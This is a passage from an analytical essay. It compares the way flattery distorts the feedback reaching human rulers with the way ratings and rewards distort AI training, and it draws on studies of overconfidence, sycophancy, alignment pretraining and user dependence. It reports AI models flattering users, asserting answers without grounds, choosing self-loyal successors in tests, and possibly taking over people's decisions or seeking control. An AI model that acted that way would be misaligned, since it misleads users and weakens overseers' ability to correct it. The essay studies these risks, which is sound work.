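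Later in the book, in the Standard Ebooks edition, Smith describes a man whose success has given him too high an opinion of himself. His honest friends think well of him, but much less highly than he thinks of himself, and he attributes the difference to "malignity and envy". He drives them away and trusts flatterers instead. Smith's example is Alexander the Great, who killed his companion Clytus for ranking the deeds of Alexander's father above Alexander's own.

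A ruler who suspects critics of envy can explain their criticism away completely. If the ruler in the tank example assumes that envious inspectors always leave out 30 tanks, a count of 100 seems to confirm the figure of 130.

Smith also gives a reason to be careful about blaming flatterers. He thinks people seldom achieve great success without some excessive self-admiration, so many leaders may have been overconfident before anyone flattered them. Success also does not always make leaders rash. According to Smith, the Duke of Marlborough won battles for ten years without a single rash action.

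### Which route fits the human cases

Saddam Hussein's air force gave him false information, but he also heard the truth from Hamdani and dismissed it, which fits the self-image explanation better. In China, the relief effort of 1961 followed accurate news of the famine, as the false-information explanation predicts, but Mao had purged Peng Dehuai in 1959 for criticizing false reports. Rewards probably explain why local officials announced impossible harvests, since many of them must have known the real figures.

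The flattered American executives kept their strategies even though they received as much bad news as other executives. This counts against false information as the cause, but reward and self-image are both still possible explanations. Overconfident executives repeated their forecasting errors, as would be expected if flattery worked through self-image, but nobody showed that flattery had made them overconfident. The captain at Portland had accurate fuel gauges and no known flatterers, and his absorption in another problem can explain his mistake without any of the three mechanisms. Putin's case is unresolved because historians do not know what his advisers told him or what he believed.

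### Experiments on power and advice

Experiments can test one part of the self-image route, the claim that more confident people give less weight to advice. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports two experiments and two correlational studies.

In the first experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote for two minutes about a time when they had power over others, some about a time when they lacked it, and a neutral group about their recent meals. Each person rated their confidence, saw another person's estimates and gave final answers. In the second experiment, which had no neutral group, 126 students estimated tuition fees at seven universities. The advice about the coins was always correct to the nearest dollar, while the advice about tuition came from earlier participants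 and varied in quality.

The researchers measured the weight people gave to advice as

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

| | Recalled lacking power | Neutral | Recalled having power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: weight on advice | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Coins: confidence (1 to 7) | 3.90 | 3.96 | 4.32 |
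| Tuition: weight on advice | 0.25 | – | 0.19 |
| Tuition: confidence score | 3.18 | – | 3.78 |
| Tuition: average final error | $8,748 | – | $10,015 |

A student who first guessed $30,000 and then heard $40,000 would move to about $32,500 if they gave the second figure a weight of 0.25, and to $31,900 if they gave it a weight of 0.19. The groups' first answers were about equally accurate, so those who recalled having power had no good reason to be more confident. In the coin experiment, people who recalled lacking power behaved much like the neutral group, which suggests that feeling powerful caused the difference.

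See and colleagues describe the powerful group's final answers as significantly less accurate, but the difference of $1,267 could be chance (p = 0.086). Their stronger evidence is that averaging each person's own answer with the advice would have reduced the mean error by $1,542 in the powerful group and by $498 in the other (p = 0.013).

Confidence explains only part of the effect of power on advice-taking. Accounting for it shrank the estimated effect by about an eighth in the coin experiment and by about half in the tuition experiment. The researchers measured confidence but did not manipulate it separately, so these shares are uncertain.

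The correlational studies found results in the same direction. Among 63 students, those who felt more powerful in their relationships gave less weight to advice (a correlation of −0.33), even though the advice was correct. In the other study, researchers surveyed 208 people about to start business school and asked their co-workers how open each person was to advice. The simple correlation between power and openness was only −0.09 and not significant, but the link became significant once the researchers controlled for other factors, including whether co-workers thought the person was a good leader.

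These studies support the step from confidence to ignoring advice, but not the earlier step from flattery to confidence, because no one in them was flattered. Recalling a memory for a few minutes is also a weak substitute for years in office. In the tuition experiment, everyone became more confident after seeing the advice, including the powerful group, which made little use of it. A leader who consults many people may therefore become surer of a decision without improving it.

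### Wrong labels, rewards and confidence in language models

In a language model, the false-information route corresponds to training data in which wrong answers are labelled as correct. The model learns those answers, and training on enough correct examples should reverse this. The reward route corresponds to reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely whatever the model "believes". Here, "believes" refers to information in the model that researchers can recover in other ways, such as by rephrasing the question.

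False information and reward often combine. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges preferred structured responses 89.5 per cent of the time. The researchers traced such biases to patterns in the data used to train reward models, so skewed labels had distorted the rewards.

Preference training may also reward confidence. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a cautious, correct one, so models learn to assert things whether or not they have grounds for them.

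*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests six models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, before and after post-training. It measures calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is 90 per cent confident in a group of answers and 70 per cent of them are right, the gap is 0.20. Post-training and the chat format together raised average accuracy by about 5 percentage points, but also raised average calibration error from 0.06 to 0.22. In each of the three model families, the error grew less in the larger model than in the smaller one.

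Models change in a similar way on open factual questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested several models with 22,267 queries and found that, before post-training, they gave confident wrong answers to at most 0.5 per cent of them. In one model, post-training raised the calibration error from 0.017 to 0.264. Its most confident errors were often about fairly obscure subjects, for which it had given low probabilities before post-training.

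This overconfidence can arise without human approval, so it is not evidence that people flattered the model. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards and found that rewarding only correct answers made models the most overconfident. Such a reward does not penalise a model for being confident when it is wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

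Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training harms models' calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that imitating example answers kept a small model well calibrated, while training on rewards or preferences made it overconfident. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the problem to instruction tuning and machine-written training data.

### A model's learned account of itself

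For flattery to work through self-image, a model would have to learn something about its own character or standing and then act on it. Two lines of research come close to showing this.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models how likely a given answer to a question was to be right, presenting the answer sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as the user's. The models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. A simpler explanation than vanity is that a model may learn to trust whatever appears in the assistant's place, because the assistant's answers in training conversations are usually good examples, while users often make mistakes.

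In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, varying the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent invented documents, in which AIs behaved well for one model and badly for the other. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations, such as whether to design a successor loyal to its developers or to itself.

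| Training text | Bad choices, situations like those in the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to situations the documents did not cover. After identical post-training and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these examples still made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

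The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so both models chose almost at random, and the change from 45 to 51 per cent means little. The bad examples had no effect in the other situations, and after post-training the model that had read them behaved better than the ordinary one. The models were also small and only picked between written options. Still, the results show that text about AI can change how a model acts when it is told that it is an AI.

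### Where "self-image" is only an analogy

Tice and colleagues varied stories about how AIs behave, not claims about how clever or important AIs are. None of these studies tested the central claim of the self-image explanation, that praising a model makes it give less weight to later correction. A model with fixed weights also can't build up self-esteem across conversations unless the system stores the praise in memory.

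Smith's vain man is confident and rejects criticism, but confidence doesn't make models as stubborn. A sycophantic model often abandons a correct answer as soon as the user objects, and post-training can make the same model both more confident in its answers and more likely to abandon them.

Confidence also affects learning differently in people and models. A person decides how much weight to give a criticism, whereas a model's training method determines that weight. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise gives one particular wrong one. If developers train it on the correct label, the push towards the right answer is proportional to 1 − p. If they reward right answers instead, the average push is proportional to p × (1 − p), the same factor that limits how far training on approval shifts a model towards agreement.

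For an undecided model (p = 0.5), these values are 0.5 for labels and 0.25 for rewards. For a confidently wrong model (p = 0.05), they are 0.95 and about 0.05. Labels therefore correct a confident error more strongly than they correct indecision, while rewards correct it much more weakly. The correction from rewards is weak because the model hardly ever tries the right answer, although the result resembles a person who won't listen.

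### Each route needs a different remedy

A leader who believes false information needs accurate reports, either from an independent check or from subordinates who can safely speak. If the leader knows the facts but keeps a bad policy because it wins praise, more reports won't help, and someone has to change what gets praised.

If the cause is self-image, the leader has to become less confident before honest reports can do much good. In *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (Perseids), Plutarch recommends an impartial survey of one's own failings, and notes that Alexander began to doubt that he was a god because he needed sleep and sex. See and colleagues also suggest reducing inflated confidence directly, and add that advice might have more influence if it came before the leader had formed an opinion, but they tested neither idea.

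Developers also have to choose between correcting labels and changing the reward. Correct labels can fix wrong answers, but they won't fix overconfidence that comes from rewarding only correct answers, because those rewards were already accurate. The developer has to change the reward, for example by subtracting the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time then loses 0.40 on average if it always claims to be certain, and 0.24 if it states 60 per cent. *Know When You're Wrong* reports that a further round of training on example answers also restored calibration without losing the gains from reinforcement learning.

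Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a way to counter a model's bias towards its own answers without retraining it. They presented the model's answer as if the user had written it, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. This improved calibration by up to 26 per cent, so the model still had some information about which answers were doubtful. If a model's conduct depends on what it has read about AI, the remedy is different training text. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the good examples only in the last tenth of the initial training.

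Plutarch also reports a remark by the philosopher Carneades, in Perseids' text, that the sons of kings learn nothing properly except riding. Their teachers praise them and their wrestling partners let them win, but a horse throws anyone who can't ride. A fall gives the prince both accurate information and a penalty, so it counters false beliefs as well as the pull of praise. It may not be enough if the prince has an inflated self-image, because he can blame the horse for the fall.

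## Whether an AI system with growing influence would hear the truth

Carneades' prince got feedback from his horse that did not depend on his rank. The table compares the main human and AI cases, including the independent check that could have provided similar feedback.

| Case | Who depended on whom | What they stood to lose | What became distorted | Independent check | What finally corrected it |
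|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq under Saddam Hussein | Officers and ministers on Saddam | Their posts, sometimes their lives | Reports on the armed forces | Visits to the troops, which he gave up | Nothing before the defeat of 2003 |
| China's famine | Officials on their superiors | Careers and freedom | Harvest figures | Peasants' letters, statisticians' private figures | The Xinyang report of 1960 and leaders' visits to villages |
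| 451 US chief executives | Managers and directors on the executive | Mainly help in getting board seats | Praise and opinions, but not the amount of bad news | Company results | In some cases, perhaps, dismissal |
| Airline crews | Junior crew on the captain | The captain's goodwill, but their lives if they kept quiet | Warnings | Fuel gauges, air traffic control | Crashes, then new training |
| Raters shown a model's labels | Raters on the developer, for pay | Nothing by disagreeing with the model | Labels | Labels from people working unaided | Comparison with those labels |
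| ChatGPT's April 2025 update | Nobody on the model's favour | Nothing | Ratings, which measured liking and not accuracy | Expert testers' impressions | Monitoring and users' feedback, within days |
| Small models trained on simulated approval | Some simulated users, by design | Nothing | Approval of harmful replies | The researchers' own checks | Nothing during training, though filters helped |

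In the human cases, people often distorted their reports because telling the truth could harm them. Nobody faced that risk in the AI cases, so those cases show little about what would happen if people had something to lose.

OpenAI also recovered much faster than Iraq or China did, because it had kept the previous version of GPT-4o and could restore it.

### The argument in six claims

The worry about a more influential AI system rests on six claims.

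1. The system keeps learning from the people who use it.
2. Much of its feedback comes from people who rely on it.
3. People rely on it more as its influence grows.
4. The more they rely on it, the worse their feedback becomes.
5. Neither the system nor its developer can undo the distortion.
6. Distorted feedback changes how the system acts, and not only what it "believes".

If all six claims are true, a system that gained influence would learn from an ever worse record and so behave worse. If each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be only about 26 per cent. But most of the claims are matters of degree, so weak versions of all six could still produce a mild form of the problem.

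The argument is based on human leaders. Over time, a leader tends to keep the people who agree and part with those who don't, until nobody is left to point out that circumstances have changed. An organization led this way can last for a long time if its surroundings stay the same, then fail when it has to do something new. On this view, power distorts a person's picture of the world, whether or not it also corrupts their morals. In the six claims, the leader's counterpart is the AI, not the user of a flattering chatbot.

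The developer of an AI system can lose critics without dismissing anyone, because dissatisfied users can leave. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 300 are not. If half of the dissatisfied users leave, the satisfaction rate rises from 70 to 82 per cent, although the system is no better. Great influence could weaken this effect, because people who need a system for their work can't easily leave. Their complaints would stay in the record if they kept making them.

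### Fixed weights slow the effect of feedback

Courtiers can work on a ruler every day, but a million compliments won't change a model whose weights stay fixed until the next release.

This delays the effect of feedback but doesn't remove it. Ratings of one version can shape the next, as happens within hours for Cursor's Composer. According to Sharma and colleagues, developers now often train models partly on synthetic data generated from written principles, but human feedback still plays a central role. A system's behavior can also drift while its weights stay fixed, because it reads the results of its earlier actions.

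An AI system can also influence later models through published text. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. One of its examples is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. The paper reports that a few lines of prompting can make other companies' models behave like Sydney.

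A much-discussed system can therefore affect its successors even if its developer ignores every rating. Later models could also learn from any overly admiring accounts written by people who depended on the system, though this is speculation.

### Who supplies the feedback

A ruler hears from a small circle of people he knows by name, who usually flatter him because he can reward or punish them. An AI model may have millions of users and usually has no way to reward or punish any of them for a rating, so they don't have this motive to flatter it.

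Large numbers of raters also help against random errors, but not against a liking for agreement that they all share.

Only about 4 per cent of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contained user feedback, according to an analysis cited in *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The users who rely most on a system could easily supply much of its feedback. Suppose a tenth of users rely on it so heavily that they use it ten times as often as everyone else. If all users give feedback in the same share of their conversations, that tenth will supply 53 per cent of the feedback.

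For many tasks, the developer can judge a model's work without anyone's opinion. A model trained mainly on checkable results, such as whether a program passes its tests, would be far less exposed to flattery than any ruler.

But these checks are missing where people's judgment seems most at risk. A developer can test a program, but has no comparable test for advice about a marriage. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They found at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. The figure was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

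### Does influence make people rely on one system?

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect people to rely on AI more. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose out to competitors that hand more decisions to AI. People have less reason to learn skills they expect AI to take over, and later find it harder to manage without AI. Some parts of life may eventually require an AI intermediary, much as dealing with the courts often requires a lawyer. Even artists and writers may come to cater to AI systems, as many already do to the algorithms that recommend their work on social media.

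The paper also compares future governments with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. These states need little tax from their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to what citizens say. Taxes on AI companies' profits could give other governments the same independence. This danger differs from flattery because citizens could complain honestly and in great numbers, and the government could still ignore them. Saddam, too, received some honest warnings and made no use of them.

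These arguments are about what might happen, but there is some evidence of a trend. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that signs of possible distortion became more common. So did a group of related conditions that includes vulnerability, dependence on Claude and treating it as an authority.

The researchers can't say why the share of conversations with signs of distortion increased. The mix of subjects changed, but that doesn't fully explain the increase, which also appeared within the riskiest subjects. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings. The share could also rise because better models give users less to complain about. For example, if 1,000 rated conversations include 50 with signs of distortion and 400 complaints about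 simple failures, the share with signs of distortion is 5 per cent. If a new model halves the complaints and nothing else changes, 800 rated conversations remain and the share rises to 6.25 per cent.

Relying on AI in general is also different from relying on one system. One person interviewed for *Feedback by Design* described switching models until one solved the problem. Someone who can do that has little to lose by criticizing any of them. The argument applies only to a system that people can't easily replace, either because it has no close competitor or because it holds years of their records and habits.

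### Do people soften their criticism of an AI?

There is little direct evidence that people spare an AI system's feelings or seek its favour as courtiers do with a ruler, and some evidence that they don't.

In the best-known experiment, from 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues had students take a lesson and a test on a computer, which then praised its own teaching. Students who rated the lesson on the same computer gave it 5.6 on a ten-point index, while those who rated it on an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5. The first group seemed to be sparing the computer's feelings, but each group had only ten students.

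*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people, and both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people are polite only to technology that is still new to them. The participants could also have assumed that the two computers were connected and been polite to both. Either way, results from a desktop computer that uses the phrase "this computer" for itself are weak evidence of how people would treat a chatbot that stores their name.

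Newer studies have similar findings. *One size fits all?* found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards other people. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) reports a 2024 experiment with 1,684 participants, whose politeness faded faster when they were talking to an AI than to a person. A human-like avatar slowed the decline. If politeness were the main cause of distorted feedback, feedback to an AI might become more honest as the conversation went on.

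People have other reasons for giving an AI poor feedback. *Feedback by Design* reports interviews with 16 users of conversational AI, 11 of whom used it regularly for complex work. Many just repeated a failed request, started a new conversation or fixed the answer themselves. Some knew an answer was wrong but found it hard to explain why, and several of the less experienced users hadn't known they could give feedback. One person admitted to yelling at the AI three or four times before giving up. None of the four groups of obstacles the researchers identified was a wish to please the AI.

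One participant sometimes wanted to correct the AI but said, "I hold back because I'm also learning from its response." This sounds more like dependence than fear. A student who needs a teacher's explanation may be equally slow to call it wrong.

The participants in these studies had little to lose by annoying a machine, but job applicants have more at stake when an AI assesses them. The University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* summarizes twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who knew that an AI would assess them changed how they presented themselves to suit what they thought it valued, for example by emphasizing analytical thinking over intuition. This is the clearest sign that people adjust what they tell an AI that has power over them. But they were describing themselves, not judging the AI's work, so an AI that learned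 from their answers would get a distorted picture of applicants, though not necessarily of its own performance.

People also change their behaviour when they know that an AI will learn from it. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which people played a bargaining game more fairly when they believed they were training an AI, apparently to teach it fairness rather than to win its favour. This made their behaviour a misleading record of how people normally bargain.

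These experiments leave out the most important comparison, between people an AI system has power over and people it doesn't. A researcher could give all participants the same AI system, with the same faults, but let it decide a bonus or a work schedule for only half of them. Each person would rate the system twice, once where the system could read the rating and once in private. If the gap between the two ratings were larger for the people the system had power over, they would be softening their criticism because of what they stood to lose.

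### Do people stop judging for themselves?

There is stronger evidence that people defer to AI without trying to please it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could answer questions or say they didn't know. People with access to AI advice, most of which was wrong, almost stopped saying "I don't know", gave wrong answers more often and felt more confident. When nothing depended on their answers, they attempted more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so the advice must have led some of them to abandon correct answers.

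Paying for accuracy partly restored participants' willingness to say "I don't know", but bonuses made no clear difference in the rating experiments by Beck and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues. Some deference may therefore come from a lack of effort, which payment can increase, and the rest from an inability to spot the error.

That inability may grow with use. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who stopped evaluating the information and code AI gave them, and then relied on it more. One was ashamed of depending on AI instead of their own knowledge. Another couldn't work out a problem alone and discovered the mistake only because a newer model explained it. The study relies on students' own accounts, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. But a person who needs one model to find another model's mistake can't independently check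 either.

A developer could easily mistake a drop in complaints for an improvement in the system. Suppose that 10 per cent of a system's answers are wrong, and that users notice and report half of the errors in the answers they check. If they check every answer, they complain about 5 per cent of them. If they come to trust the system and check only one answer in five, complaints fall to 1 per cent, even though the system makes as many mistakes as before.

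Deference is sometimes justified, as when patients defer to doctors who know more than they do, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating all deference to AI as harmful. But even justified deference leaves fewer people looking for errors, so the remaining errors may last longer.

The Claude.ai study also contains some extreme cases. Users with severe dependence asked Claude what to do before almost every action, down to whether to shower or eat first, and were distressed by message limits. Others treated Claude as a romantic partner. Sharma and colleagues mention that attached users might put pleasing the AI ahead of their own interests, which would come close to flattery, but they did not measure how often this happens.

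The researchers also did not report whether dependent users gave higher ratings. Dependent users did not necessarily give a thumbs-up more often, even though possible distortion was more common in conversations with signs of dependence and users tended to approve of conversations with possible distortion. They might complain the most when Claude fails them, since they need it most. Anthropic could find out by comparing ratings across the four levels of dependence the researchers had already defined.

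### Could a developer repair the feedback?

Unlike a ruler, who can't forget a decade of praise, an AI developer can throw away a month of ratings, retrain the model without them and compare the two versions. The developer can also collect blind labels, plant known errors, pay strangers to criticize the model, or train raters to challenge it, as airlines train co-pilots to challenge captains. These options are strong reasons to think the distortion is avoidable.

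Better design can improve ordinary users' feedback too. *Feedback by Design* presents a chat interface with six features meant to remove the obstacles to feedback that it identified. Twenty people tried both this interface and ordinary ChatGPT, and they gave more frequent and better feedback with the new one. The interface helps people who know that an answer is wrong but struggle to say so, though it does less for people who no longer notice the errors.

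Blind labelling, in which raters don't see the model's answer, works less well if the raters rely on the model, because they may already have learned its mistakes. Suppose a model is right on 80 per cent of questions, and blind raters share 30 per cent of its errors because they use it every day. If they make no other mistakes, the model's measured accuracy will be 86 per cent. Adding more raters who learned from the same model won't correct this. The developer would need people who learned the subject from another source, and they may become harder to find as the system's influence grows.

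Developers also use AI to examine AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI decisions in government may become too complex for people to review without more AI. The Claude.ai study already did this on a smaller scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the risk in the rest. About 60 per cent of the conversations had been with another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5. Without AI, the researchers would have learned much less, because no team of people could have read 1.5 million private conversations.

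Sharma and colleagues compared Claude's ratings with human ones, and more than 95 per cent were within one level of the human rating. This check is useful but loose, because the scale had only four levels and random ratings spread evenly across them would be that close 62.5 per cent of the time. It would also miss any blind spot that the human raters shared with Claude.

A developer must also want to make the repair. In Hanson's account, bosses prefer agreement because it makes them look good to others. High ratings can make a company look good too, and OpenAI released its April 2025 update partly because users liked it. But a developer's own programmers may depend on its models, and they will soon notice if the code stops working. Commercial pressure therefore favours accurate feedback about code more than it favours accurate feedback about flattering advice.

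### Power without a taste for it

A ruler who believes false reports makes bad decisions but may keep the same aims. But when a developer trains a model on approval, the feedback directly changes the model's behaviour. The GPT-4o update and the experiment by Williams and colleagues both showed this, so the claim that distorted feedback changes conduct is among the best supported of the six.

It is less clear that the change would look like human corruption. One evolutionary explanation for such corruption is that people who used power to get more food and mates for themselves and their families left more descendants, so we inherited a tendency to enjoy power. A young revolutionary may sincerely want to serve the tribe and then, once in charge, feel he deserves extra wives and privileges. He didn't plan this and may never notice it.

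A language model has no such history, so there is no reason to assume status would tempt it in the same way. But the explanation is hard to test even in people, and it covers only one reason for seeking power. Money, allies and control are useful for almost any goal, so a system that pursued goals could seek them without enjoying them.

Most of the argument applies even if an AI system has no desire for power. The system whose answer drifted from 10 to 15 had no desires and still ended up wrong. Many rulers made their feedback worse by dismissing critics or punishing honest people, and a model that doesn't desire status has no reason of its own to do this. But a developer could degrade the model's feedback in the same way by removing a critical rater for disagreeing with the majority.

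Training on approval could also teach a model to take control of people's decisions because they want it to. Sharma and colleagues found a few conversations in which users treated Claude as a mentor, a master or a god, and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Users also tended to approve of conversations in which they handed over personal decisions. A developer who trained only on their ratings would therefore teach the model to decide more for people, who might then rely on it more.
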